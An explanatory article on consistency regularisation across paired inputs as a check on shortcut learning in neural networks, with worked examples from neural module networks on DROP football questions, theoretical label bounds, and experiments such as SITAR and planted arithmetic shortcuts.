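# Consistency regularisation on paired inputs as a constraint on shortcut learning

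## Why a network can answer correctly without doing the intended computation

Consistency regularisation on paired inputs adds a penalty to a neural network's training objective when the network handles the same intermediate step differently in two inputs that both need it. The penalty depends only on whether the two results match, so nobody has to know the correct result of the step. Researchers use the method because a network trained only on final answers can often produce them without the intended reasoning, and then gives wrong answers when the inputs change.

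A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a number that grows with the network's error. If the loss depends only on the final answers, two networks that give the same answers have the same loss, even if they compute those answers differently.

### Finding, then counting

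*Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses the running example of a question about a written summary of an American football game, "How many field goals were scored?" (a field goal is a kick between the posts). The intended solution is to find every field goal in the summary and then count them. These intermediate steps, finding and counting, are the solution's *sub-computations*.

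The model is a neural module network, which runs a separate trained component for each step, so we can see which phrases the "find" component selected. That selection is a *latent decision*, meaning the model's output for a sub-computation with no label in the training data. The data include the answer, say 3, but not the list of kicks. Training only on the final answer is called *end-task supervision*. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's intermediate outputs match those the intended sub-computations would produce.

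"What was the shortest field goal?" has a different answer, a number of yards, but answering it also starts with finding all the field goals. The two questions are *paired inputs*, meaning that their intended solutions share a sub-computation.

### What the answer leaves open

Suppose the summary contains twenty phrases that "find" could select, and the answer is 3. Selecting any three phrases produces that answer, so there are 1,140 possible selections, only one of which is right. Other training examples can rule out some of the wrong selections, because the same parameters have to work for every example, but they may still leave more than one possibility.

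Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, count the alternatives in a very small case. A network must assign the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of image. Training reveals only that the first and fourth digits sum to 3, and that the second and third do too. If no digit may repeat, eight assignments satisfy both sums, and seven of them are wrong. More examples of the same two sums eliminate none of the seven. A direct label for the second image does help: it leaves two assignments. (The paper gives four, which is the count when digits may repeat.)

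The wrong assignments matter once somebody reuses the intermediate step. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network whose "red light" detector fires for both will stop correctly every time. But suppose a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. When there is a pedestrian, the network still outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the car drives on. Marconato and colleagues point out that accuracy on the original task cannot reveal this confusion.

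### Memorised answers, stray cues and misplaced work

A network can fail in several ways and still answer correctly. The simplest is memorisation, where the network stores answers to particular training inputs. For example, it might associate the wording of one game summary with the number 3. Gupta and colleagues warn that their model's components can behave wrongly and still give correct answers, "effectively memorizing the training data". Testing the network on new examples of the same kind usually reveals memorisation.

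A *shortcut* is a rule that gives correct answers on the training data without the intended computation, but fails when conditions change. Shortcuts are hard to catch because they also work on new data that resembles the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. This second test was an *out-of-distribution test*, meaning that its inputs differed systematically from the training data.

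Language datasets contain similar cues. People wrote the questions in HotpotQA to require facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with eight irrelevant ones. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. A reader is meant to identify the animal, the bonobo, and then look up its old name. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can skip the first step. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each paragraph in isolation. It scored 67.08 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs to 100, close to the best systems of the day. They also examined 100 questions with this linked structure by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs.

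Min and colleagues then swapped in irrelevant paragraphs chosen to mislead the model, and its score dropped to 46.84. Retraining on such paragraphs raised the score to 60.10, although the model still could not combine two paragraphs. Cleaning up the data had removed one cue but left others, which is a reason to look at the training objective as well.

A network can also answer correctly while doing part of the computation in the wrong step. For "Who kicked the longest field goal?", Gupta and colleagues found that "find" often returned only the longest kick, so the comparison happened there instead of in the later step meant to pick the maximum. The answer was still right, but this behaviour hurt counting questions, which need "find" to return every kick.

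Written reasoning has the same ambiguity. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96 (the arithmetic wraps around at 97). A network can get the last number from the middle expression or directly from the first one, and on clean data both routes give zero loss. To see which route the networks used, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the final answer changed. With few errors in the training chains, the networks used the middle step. Above a critical rate of errors in that step, they still wrote it down but did not use it to get the answer.

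### Two experiments from 2026

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, tested whether networks can run familiar functions in an unfamiliar order. They used small three-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The functions sorted the letters in a string, shifted each letter forward in the alphabet, kept only the vowels, returned the most frequent letter, and joined or merged two strings. They trained the "direct" models on final outputs only.

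Different sequences of functions can produce the same result. Sorting a string does not change its most frequent letter, so "sort, then take the most frequent" is equivalent to "take the most frequent". Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. They grouped sequences of six functions into classes, linking two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of 1,000 random inputs, and then varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training set. Direct models got 0.4% of test outputs right when no test sequence had an equivalent, 10.0% when half did, and 78.2% when all did. On a control set of random one-to-one letter substitutions, where equivalences do not arise, direct models scored zero on new sequences. Most of the apparent skill at recombining steps was the reuse of an overall input-output rule already covered in training.

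Pruthi and colleagues trained "step-by-step" models on labels for the intermediate outputs, and these models performed far better on new sequences. But on the string functions, their final outputs were right more often than their full chains, so even with these labels, some right answers followed wrong intermediate steps. For example, a badly sorted string can still give the right answer if the next step takes the most frequent letter. The two accuracies were identical on the one-to-one substitutions, where a wrong letter midway normally leads to a wrong letter at the end.

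In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts. Their transformers evaluated nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. A chain-of-thought model, which writes out its intermediate steps, had the whole trace of the calculation in its context. A recursive model with the same basic architecture handled each sub-expression in a fresh context that contained nothing else.

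In one construction, the expression adds a number y to the fourth power of an inner result z. During training, the researchers chose y so that the total always equalled z. For example, if z is 3, its fourth power is 81, which leaves a remainder of 1, so they set y to 2 and the answer is 3. A network can therefore answer every training example correctly by copying z from the trace. At test, they drew y without this constraint. If y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but copying still gives 3.

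The other constructions hid the signal elsewhere in the trace. Each test used 300 expressions with the shortcut intact and 300 with it broken.

| Planted shortcut | Chain-of-thought accuracy, intact | Chain-of-thought accuracy, broken | Chain-of-thought answers matching the broken shortcut | Recursive accuracy, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an inner result | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
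| Copy a number from a hidden helper step | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Add the first three inner results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Add the last three inner results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Add the positions of inner results equal to zero | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Check whether the answer sits at an odd or even position | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The column of matching answers shows that the errors were not random. The model kept applying a rule that had stopped being valid. Yang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity, because training tends to favour the shorter of two rules that fit the data, and copying a digit is a shorter rule than computing one. The planted signals agreed with the answer in every training example, which natural cues rarely do, so the figures provide little evidence about how often ordinary training fails this badly.

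The recursive model did not use the shortcut because it had no access to the information the shortcut requires. A consistency loss instead changes the training objective and leaves the network's access to the input unchanged.

### A penalty for disagreement

A *consistency loss* is a training term that penalises disagreement between a model's behaviour on paired inputs. In its general form,

total loss = task loss + λ × disagreement

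The task loss measures error on the final answer. The designer picks the weight λ. When λ is zero, only end-task supervision remains, and when it is very large, agreement matters more than being right. The disagreement can be in final answers (*output-level consistency*) or in latent decisions and internal activations (*latent-level consistency*).

Gupta and colleagues apply the term to the "find" step. Its output is a probability distribution over the words of the passage, so they need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

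KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a passage has only two candidate phrases. For one question "find" gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and for the paired question 0.6 and 0.4. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226

KL(q‖p) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311

The order of the two distributions matters, which is a problem when there is no reason to choose either question as the reference. The symmetric form adds the values for both directions and gives about 0.54. With λ at 0.5, this pair would add about 0.27 to the loss, and training could lower that amount by moving either distribution towards the other. A value of zero would mean that the two selections match, whether or not they are correct.

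Some methods instead use a *contrastive objective*, a loss that pulls representations of matching items together and pushes those of non-matching items apart. Without the push, a network could minimise the loss by giving every input the same representation.

### From altered copies to different questions

Penalising disagreement comes from semi-supervised learning, where only a few training examples have labels. Early methods added a little noise to an input, or to the network's internal state, and penalised any change in the output. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, replaced the noise with realistic alterations. For example, they paraphrased sentences by translating them from English into French and back. Their loss adds a term for disagreement between the predictions on the original and the altered copy, weighted by λ, which was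 1 in most experiments. On IMDb film reviews, a model trained with 20 labelled examples and unlabelled text had an error rate of 4.20%, lower than the best earlier model trained with 25,000 labelled examples.

The method assumes that altering an example does not change its true label. Xie and colleagues explain its benefit by treating each example as a point, with a line to every altered copy of it. The consistency loss spreads a known label along these lines to every point they reach, but a cluster with no labelled point stays undetermined.

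Xie and colleagues compared one prediction per input. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) covers tasks in which every word needs its own label, where the penalty is the average KL divergence across the words. In both cases, the two inputs are versions of the same text, and their correct outputs correspond.

Other researchers extended the requirement to different inputs whose final answers have a known logical relation. Gupta and colleagues treat that work as a special case of their own loss, with the disagreement term on the outputs. The two field-goal questions do not fit that case, because a count and a distance in yards need not match, so the loss has to compare the "find" step instead. This comparison requires neither the correct list of kicks nor an answer to the second question, so Gupta and colleagues could add new questions such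 as "What were the field goals?" without labelling them. Pairing different questions takes more work than translating a sentence back and forth, which produces a pair automatically, because a person or program has to establish that the questions share a step.

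## What agreement between paired inputs rules out

A pair is worth finding only if it rules out wrong selections that the answers alone allow. In a short enough passage, we can list every selection and see which ones remain.

### Three kicks, seven selections

Suppose a game summary mentions three field goals, of 22, 35 and 48 yards, and "find" can return any one or more of them, which gives seven possible selections. Suppose too that the later steps are always correct, so the step for "longest" always returns the largest distance it receives.

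The longest field goal was 48 yards. "Find" can lead to that answer by returning any selection that includes the 48-yard kick, and four of the seven possible selections do. Four also work for "What was the shortest field goal?", because they include the 22-yard kick. "How many field goals were scored?" needs all three kicks, so only one selection works.

End-task supervision allows a different selection for each question. The same component runs each time, but as Gupta and colleagues explain, its input for "field goal" comes from a language model that has already mixed in the rest of the question, so the word "longest" can affect what it selects. The answers are therefore consistent with 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 combinations of selections, 15 of which contain at least one wrong selection.

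A rule that linked questions must share one selection gives these counts:

| Linked questions | Shared selections that fit the answers |
|---|---|
| "Longest" and an unlabelled question, "What were the field goals?" | 4 |
| "Longest" and "shortest" | 2 |
| "Longest", "shortest" and "how many" | 1 |

"Longest" and "shortest" together require both the 22-yard and the 48-yard kick, so only the 35-yard kick could be missing, and the count rules that out. The unlabelled question excludes nothing, because it comes without an answer. A network that returns only the 48-yard kick for "longest" can return the same kick for the unlabelled question without penalty.

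Useful pairs therefore link questions whose shortcuts conflict. Returning only the longest kick gives a wrong answer to "shortest", and vice versa. Pairing "longest" with "how many" would also be enough in principle, since only the full set has three members, but the network has to learn to count too, and some passages have no counting question. When Gupta and colleagues added pairs for only those two question types, the network kept using the shortcut, and counting improved far less than when they linked all three.

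### Fewer functions that fit

The same reasoning applies to any network. The labels narrow the functions it could compute, across all settings of its parameters, to those that answer every training question correctly. The consistency loss narrows them further, to those that also treat both members of each pair alike. If the pairs are sound, the intended function meets both conditions, so the loss rules out wrong functions and keeps the intended one.

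In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) train networks to imitate algorithms such as sorting. They describe their method as grouping inputs on which the algorithm goes through the same steps, then limiting the search to functions that act the same way on every input in a group.

Marconato and colleagues count the remaining functions in a case small enough to check by hand. An image shows two bits, and the label records whether they differ. A network could read each of the four possible images as any of four pairs of bits, so there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to read them all. Sixteen of these always produce the right label, but fifteen of the sixteen misread at least one image. If the network must read each bit by a fixed rule, whatever the other bit is, only two ways remain, the correct one and one that swaps 0 and 1 throughout.

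Marconato and colleagues impose this rule through the network's design, but a consistency loss on pairs of images that share a bit would also impose it, removing fourteen of the fifteen shortcuts. The remaining shortcut swaps 0 and 1 everywhere. More pairs of the same kind could not remove it, because the swap still gives both images in every pair the same value.

These counts assume that training brings both losses to exactly zero. In practice, a network can keep a little disagreement if removing it would lower accuracy too much.

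### How many labels agreement can replace

Balcan and Blum, in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, turned this argument into a bound on the number of labels a learner needs. They define a compatibility score χ(f, x), between 0 and 1, for how well a candidate function f fits a prior belief about an example x. The average of 1 − χ is the function's *unlabelled error rate*, which can be measured without labels.

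The score can also apply to groups of examples. For paired inputs, χ can be 1 when f treats both members alike and 0 when it does not, so the unlabelled error rate is the share of pairs that f treats inconsistently. Balcan and Blum give the example of the word "plant", which can mean a tree or a factory. If the word appears twice in a document, it probably has the same meaning both times, so a good classifier should usually give both occurrences the same label.

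Let C be a finite set of candidate functions, and C(ε) the subset whose unlabelled error rate is at most ε. Assume that the correct function is in C and treats every pair alike. Balcan and Blum prove that the following numbers are sufficient:

pairs = (1/ε) × [ln |C| + ln(2/δ)]

labelled examples = (1/ε) × [ln |C(ε)| + ln(2/δ)]

With that much data, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every candidate that fits all the labels and gives both inputs in each pair the same prediction has a true error rate of at most ε.

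The first stage of the proof uses the pairs. A candidate that treats more than a share ε of all pairs inconsistently passes m random pairs with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. With enough pairs, it is unlikely that any such candidate passes. In the second stage, labels are needed only to separate the candidates in C(ε), not all of C.

With a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first formula gives 176 pairs. If every candidate passed the consistency test, the second formula would give 176 labels. If only 1,000 candidates are in C(ε), it gives 106 labels, and if only ten are, 60. The savings are modest because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so discarding 99.9% of them saves about 40% of the labels.

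The assumptions are demanding. The examples must be independent random draws from the distribution on which the function will later be tested, and the learner must be able to find a function that meets both requirements, which can be hard. The correct function must also pass the consistency test on every pair. If it fails on a fraction t of pairs, Balcan and Blum's bound requires (2/ε²) × [ln |C| + ln(4/δ)] pairs, which is 3,640 in this example, and the labels must distinguish among all candidates whose unlabelled error rate is at most t + 2ε.

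A badly mistaken assumption about compatibility can make the learner perform worse than it would with no unlabelled data. Balcan and Blum limit this damage by alternating between two rankings of the candidates, one based on compatibility and one chosen in advance.

For shortcut learning, the definition of error matters more than any of these conditions. The theorem defines error as wrong final answers on the same distribution, so a shortcut that answers correctly there has zero error. The bound therefore explains how agreement can reduce the need for labels, but it does not guarantee faithfulness. The field-goal count can address faithfulness because it distinguishes two networks when "find" returns different kicks, even if their answers match.

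### Agreement compared with extra labelled copies

A simpler way to use an altered copy of an example is to give it the original's label and add it to the training data. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compares how much the two methods learn from the same copies.

They obtain an exact answer for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of d features. There are N original examples, and their labels contain random noise with variance σ². The altered copies vary the features in d_aug independent directions that have no effect on the true label. The expected excess error, meaning the error above that of the true weights, is

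with a consistency loss: (d − d_aug) × σ²/N

with labelled copies: (d − d_aug + d′) × σ²/N

where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the alterations. One of their simulations has 30 features, 50 examples and a noise variance of 1. If the copies vary 20 directions, the consistency loss gives an excess error of 0.2, and labelled copies give something between 0.2 and 0.6.

An example with one irrelevant feature shows where the difference comes from. If each copy doubles the feature's value x, agreement between the original and the copy requires w × x = w × 2x, so the weight w must be zero. Least-squares fitting on the originals and labelled copies only shrinks the weight to 0.6 times what the originals alone would give, so the model still fits some noise. If each copy instead reverses the sign of x, which is the case where d′ is 0, both methods set the weight to zero.

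This result holds only when the outputs for paired inputs agree exactly and the alterations never change the true label. It concerns error on the training inputs and their copies. For a two-layer network, Yang, Dong and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error, which is weaker evidence than comparing the errors themselves. The consistency loss has the largest advantage in these bounds when the alterations are strong and the copies are few.

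Their experiments support this. They trained an image classifier on 10,000 labelled photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With one altered copy per photograph, accuracy was 70.06% with the consistency loss and 67.92% with labelled copies. With fifteen copies, the accuracies were 70.31% and 69.30%, so the gap narrowed from 2.14 to 1.01 percentage points.

Both methods in this comparison use copies with the same final answer as the original, which limits how much they can constrain an intermediate step. For example, if five correctly labelled wordings of the "longest" question each permit four selections, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations. A consistency loss on "find" reduces these to the four in which every wording has the same selection, but it cannot narrow them to one, because all five wordings permit the same shortcut.

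### What can still go wrong

A consistency loss removes a shortcut only if some pair exposes it. If the game summary also included a 30-yard touchdown pass that "find" could mistake for a field goal, linking all three questions would leave two shared selections, because the pass could replace the 35-yard kick. Both selections give a longest distance of 48, a shortest of 22 and a count of 3. Adding a question whose answer depends on the 35-yard kick, such as one about the second-longest field goal, can remove this shortcut. Similarly, a consistency loss doesn't penalise a language model that misbehaves in the same way with and without a misleading cue.

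It is hard to know when there are enough such questions. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of constraints leaves only the intended assignment is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Constraints can rule out every swap of two values and still allow an unintended assignment. Suppose training reveals only that each of three digits is one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks this pattern, but replacing every digit with the next one preserves it.

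A few direct labels can resolve what the constraints leave ambiguous. Takemura and colleagues show that in favourable cases the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. In the worst case, every item that is still ambiguous needs a label.

A constant output also satisfies any agreement constraint. The task loss discourages this when the answers depend on different selections, but a model can still lose distinctions that don't affect the answers. The driving network that confused pedestrians with red lights had lost such a distinction.

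Contrastive objectives counter this, but they require knowing which items do not match. Another remedy is to make the network reconstruct its input from its latent decisions, which it cannot do if two different inputs lead to the same decisions. *Functional Regularization for Representation Learning* (2020) analyses reconstruction, like Balcan and Blum's consistency tests, as a requirement that rules out candidate functions without using labels.

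A model can keep the values distinct and still assign them to the wrong inputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) gives the example of three bits labelled by their parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The labels alone allow 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 ways of reading the eight possible inputs. Reconstruction reduces these to 4! × 4! = 576, but 575 of them are still wrong because they assign some readings to the wrong inputs, even though each input gets a different one.

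In other tasks, requiring different digits to get different labels is enough to rule out every wrong assignment. An example from Takemura and colleagues uses images of the digits 0 to 4 and gives the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three assignments fit those sums, but only the correct one gives each digit a different label.

Wrongly matched pairs can rule out the intended function. Suppose a program pairs "How many field goals were scored?" with "How many field goals were scored in the first half?" as needing the same selection, and the answers are 3 and 2. The same selection can't contain both three kicks and two, so the network must either get at least one answer wrong or make different selections for the two questions. If the first-half question has no label, nothing in the data reveals the mistake, and training pushes the network to select all three kicks for both questions.

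The obvious remedy is a stricter test of which questions match. Gupta and colleagues score similarity of meaning automatically, but the score was high for "Jay Feely's field goal" and "Janikowski's field goal", which are different events, so they also require both phrases to mention the same entities. Stricter tests also reject some valid pairs, which loses the constraints those pairs would have added.

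Lowering λ, the weight of the consistency loss, limits the damage from bad pairs but equally weakens the effect of good ones. In the photograph experiments, Yang, Dong and colleagues varied how many transformations they applied to each copy. With one transformation, the consistency loss gave higher accuracy than training on labelled copies, at 70.66% against 68.56%. With ten, it gave lower accuracy, at 68.95% against 69.66%, probably because some copies no longer showed a recognisable member of the original class. The best λ depends on how often this happens, which the designer rarely knows in advance. In a separate comparison, raising λ from 5 to 20 cut accuracy from 70.56% to 68.65%.

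Even a correctly matched pair can do harm if the loss compares the wrong part of the network. When one question contains "longest" and its pair contains "shortest", the "find" step should give the same output for both. But if the loss compared the activations that represent each whole question, the network could reduce the loss by erasing the difference between the two words, which the next step needs to choose between the maximum and the minimum.

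Designers can avoid this by comparing only the output of the shared step, which lets other layers keep the details. Work on images also suggests that forcing internal features to match can discard useful information. Fan, Kukleva and Schiele (2021) found in *Revisiting Consistency Regularization for Semi-Supervised Learning* that pulling together the features of differently altered images improved performance, but pushing them apart improved it further. However, any information the network keeps for a legitimate purpose is also available to a shortcut.

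### Perturbing a suspected shortcut

The methods so far require someone to know that two inputs share a step, or that an alteration leaves the answer unchanged. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) instead creates pairs by perturbing the features that look most like shortcuts. This doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, or any training examples that contradict it.

Pal and colleagues' method, SITAR, first trains a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. A penalty during training encourages each number to describe a separate property, such as colour or stroke shape. SITAR then measures how strongly each number correlates with the label. Pal and colleagues assume that the numbers describing shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label than those describing the intended features.

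Next, SITAR adds random noise to each number in proportion to its correlation. The original list and the noisy list form the pair. A classifier must predict the right label from the noisy list, and a consistency loss penalises the squared difference between its outputs on the two lists. When the noise is small, the average consistency loss is approximately

α² × Σ vⱼ² × ‖∂f/∂zⱼ‖²

α sets the overall amount of noise, vⱼ is the correlation of the j-th number with the label, and ‖∂f/∂zⱼ‖ measures how sharply the classifier's output changes with that number. Because the formula squares the correlation, the penalty concentrates on the suspected shortcuts most strongly correlated with the label. In a test with coloured digits, the number that controlled colour had a correlation of about 0.72, which gives a weight of 0.52. A correlation of 0.1 would give a weight of 0.01.

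In that test, the classifier had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Pal and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a network using only shape could reach about 75% accuracy. They then coloured the digits so that colour predicted the label to varying degrees, and reversed that relation in a shifted test set.

| Training images whose colour matched the label | Ordinary training, unshifted test | Ordinary training, shifted test | SITAR, unshifted test | SITAR, shifted test |
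|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 70.3% |

The last row is the hardest case, because colour predicts every training label and the data give no reason to prefer shape. Two earlier methods that give more weight to examples the shortcut gets wrong also scored zero on the shifted test, since there were no such examples. In the first row, colour carries no information, so there is no shortcut to remove, and SITAR loses more than five points on the unshifted test.

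Pal and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Adding equal noise to every number did not improve accuracy on the shifted test, so the noise has to be targeted. When the compressed numbers mixed several properties, accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as with ordinary training. Setting the weight of the consistency loss to zero also removed the benefit, even though the classifier still trained on noisy lists.

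The results on photographs were less even. In one test of recognising blond hair, the training set contained only blond women and non-blond men. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 27.51% with ordinary training to 58.88% with SITAR. In another test, every training image of a waterbird had a water background and every landbird had a land background. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose only from 23.85% to 31.04%, which is still below random guessing between two classes. Pal and colleagues attribute the small gain to the background being spread across the image and hard to isolate in a few numbers. On medical scans from hospitals not in the training data, the gain was 1.6 points, smaller than the variation between SITAR's training runs.

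The method cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate feature that predicts the label very well. In the digit test, one number represented mostly colour, while several weakly correlated numbers described shape, so the noise fell mainly on colour. If a single number captured the intended feature and correlated with the label more strongly than the shortcut did, SITAR would make the classifier less sensitive to that feature.

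## Reading comprehension with shared program steps

Gupta and colleagues used training questions that each came with a program, a list of the steps needed to answer it. They paired questions whose programs shared a step, so they did not have to guess which features were shortcuts. They also measured whether the network's intermediate selections improved along with its answers.

### Questions about football and history

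The questions came from *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, with an emphasis on American football summaries and history. Paid online workers wrote the questions, which need counting, sorting, arithmetic or comparison, and the dataset includes only those that an existing reading system got wrong.

A DROP training passage has about 14 questions on average, so several often concern the same events, which makes pairs easy to find. About two thirds of the answers are numbers, which reveal little about the phrases that led to them. DROP's version of F1 gives no credit for a wrong number, even if other words match.

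### Programs built from trained modules

Neural module networks began with questions about images. *Neural Module Networks* (2015) describes how to arrange the trained components, called modules, to follow the structure of the question. Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, adapted the design to written passages. A trained parser turns "How many field goals were scored?" into the program

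count(find[field goals])

and the modules run it from the inside out. "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" needs a longer program. "Find" locates the field goals, "filter" keeps those from the second quarter, another module picks the one with the largest number, and a last one moves from that kick to the kicker's name.

The modules pass on weights instead of definite sets. "Find" compares "field goal" with every word in the passage and outputs weights that add up to 1. Training measures how a slight change in the parameters would alter the probability of the right answer, so the modules' outputs must change gradually. A definite set would either stay the same or change abruptly.

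"Count" has to turn such weights into a number. Given the weights 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0.4 for six successive words, it should output 2, because the weight falls on two separate groups of words. A small neural network has to learn this rule, and Gupta, Lin and colleagues found its training unstable. They attribute this partly to the weak feedback from the answers. Their full network scored 77.4 F1 on the questions its modules could handle, against 76.5 for MTMSN, a network that answers without a program. On counting questions it scored 55.7, against MTMSN's 61.6.

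### Why "find" settles on the longest kick

The module for "longest" also works with probabilities. It calculates the chance that each number would be the largest of three random draws from the weights it receives. For the j-th number in increasing order,

P(largest is xⱼ) = P(x ≤ xⱼ)³ − P(x ≤ xⱼ₋₁)³

If "find" correctly gives each kick in the passage with kicks of 22, 35 and 48 yards a weight of one third, the 48-yard kick gets a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 0.70. If "find" instead puts all its weight on the 48-yard kick, the probability is 1. The loss on the answer is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is 0.35 for the correct selection and zero for the shortcut. End-task supervision therefore pushes "find" towards the shortcut.

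"Find" can respond to this push because the word "longest" affects its input, which comes from a language model called BERT.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, had already shown that this kind of failure is common. They marked the correct output of every module for 215 DROP questions and compared it with what the modules produced. Their measure of error for one module is

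error = −Σ ln(weight on phrase i)

where the sum covers all the phrases the module should select. Lower is better, but the minimum depends on the number of phrases. For three field goals it is 3.30, when each has a weight of one third.

Networks that learned from answers and correct programs had an average error of 11.2. Adding labels for some of the intermediate outputs reduced the error to 6.5 but barely changed F1, which went from 65.3 to 65.7. The labels improved F1 far more on unfamiliar questions. When Subramanian and colleagues trained on "maximum" and "greater than" questions and tested on "minimum" and "less than", F1 was 32.3 without the labels and 78.3 with them.

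In networks that judged whether a sentence correctly described two images, a version with a flexible "count" module that had its own access to the image reached 71.2% accuracy, but its modules scored only 0.11 for faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing that module with a simpler one that just added up the probabilities from the "find" module raised faithfulness to 0.28 and lowered accuracy to 68.4%. A module with enough freedom can do an earlier module's work, as in one example where "find" produced meaningless probabilities and the flexible "count" module still gave the correct answer, three.

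Another remedy was to give each module only its own part of the sentence, so that "find" received "llamas" but not "eating". Combined with some training on labelled objects and a "count" module of intermediate flexibility, this raised faithfulness to 0.47, with 68.7% accuracy. The more faithful networks did no better on longer or unfamiliar sentences about images, and the least faithful one tended to do best, so correct intermediate steps do not guarantee better generalisation.

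### Matching steps and comparing outputs

Labelling intermediate outputs takes work, and hiding context can remove information that a module needs. A consistency loss avoids both problems, but it requires a way to recognise when two inputs share a step.

Gupta and colleagues treat each program as a tree, where each module feeds its output to the one above it. Two questions form a pair if their trees share a branch, with the same modules in the same arrangement and phrases that mean the same thing. For example, "find[passing touchdowns]" matches "find[touchdown passes]" but not "find[touchdown runs]". The shared branch could in principle be any size, but in the experiments they matched only the "find" modules at the ends of the branches.

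The outputs can differ even when the two phrases are identical, because BERT encodes the whole question together with the passage. The wording of the question therefore changes the representations of both "field goal" and the words in the passage.

A question with two "find" steps can have a separate partner for each step. Gupta and colleagues added the symmetric KL divergence to three existing losses without a separate weight (λ = 1). Of those three, one rewards the correct program, another rewards the correct answer, and the third, from the 2019 network, encourages modules to connect an event to numbers, dates and details within ten words of it.

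The 2019 network had also learned from rough labels for some intermediate outputs. A program produced these labels by assuming that the number nearest to each "touchdown" was its length. Gupta and colleagues left them out, so the labels cannot explain any improvement in the selections.

### Three sources of pairs

The training set had 18,299 questions. Gupta and colleagues obtained pairs by searching this set, filling in templates and generating questions with a language model.

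| Source | Rule | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions | Two questions about the same passage have matching "find" phrases | 7,018 pairings, covering 6,039 questions |
| Templates | A program rewrites an existing question so that it keeps the "find" step | Pairs for 10,882 questions |
| Language model | A generated question has a "find" phrase that matches an existing one | 2,632 new questions, paired with 2,079 existing ones |

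The search used the test of similar meaning and matching entities described earlier, with a similarity threshold of 0.6. One pair concerned a battle of 1459. The first question asked for the name of the Yorkist defeat at Ludford Bridge, and the second asked whether that defeat came before a period of pillaging. Both require the network to find the defeat.

The main template puts "What were the" in front of the phrase, producing questions such as "What were the field goals?" If questions about the "longest", "shortest" and "how many" field goals each have to agree with this new question, they also have to agree with one another. For questions that compare two dates, the template makes a separate question for each event, such as "When did the Battle of Drumclog?" The grammar is wrong, but the question still isolates one "find" step. Another template replaces a superlative with its opposite,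 for example "largest" with "smallest".

To generate questions, Gupta and colleagues trained BART, a text-writing model, on SQuAD, a dataset whose answers are phrases from a passage. They picked ten numbers or dates at random from each DROP passage and had the model write a question for each. One DROP question asks by how many percentage points the non-Hispanic White population fell between 1990 and 2010, and its generated partner asks for the percentage in 2010.

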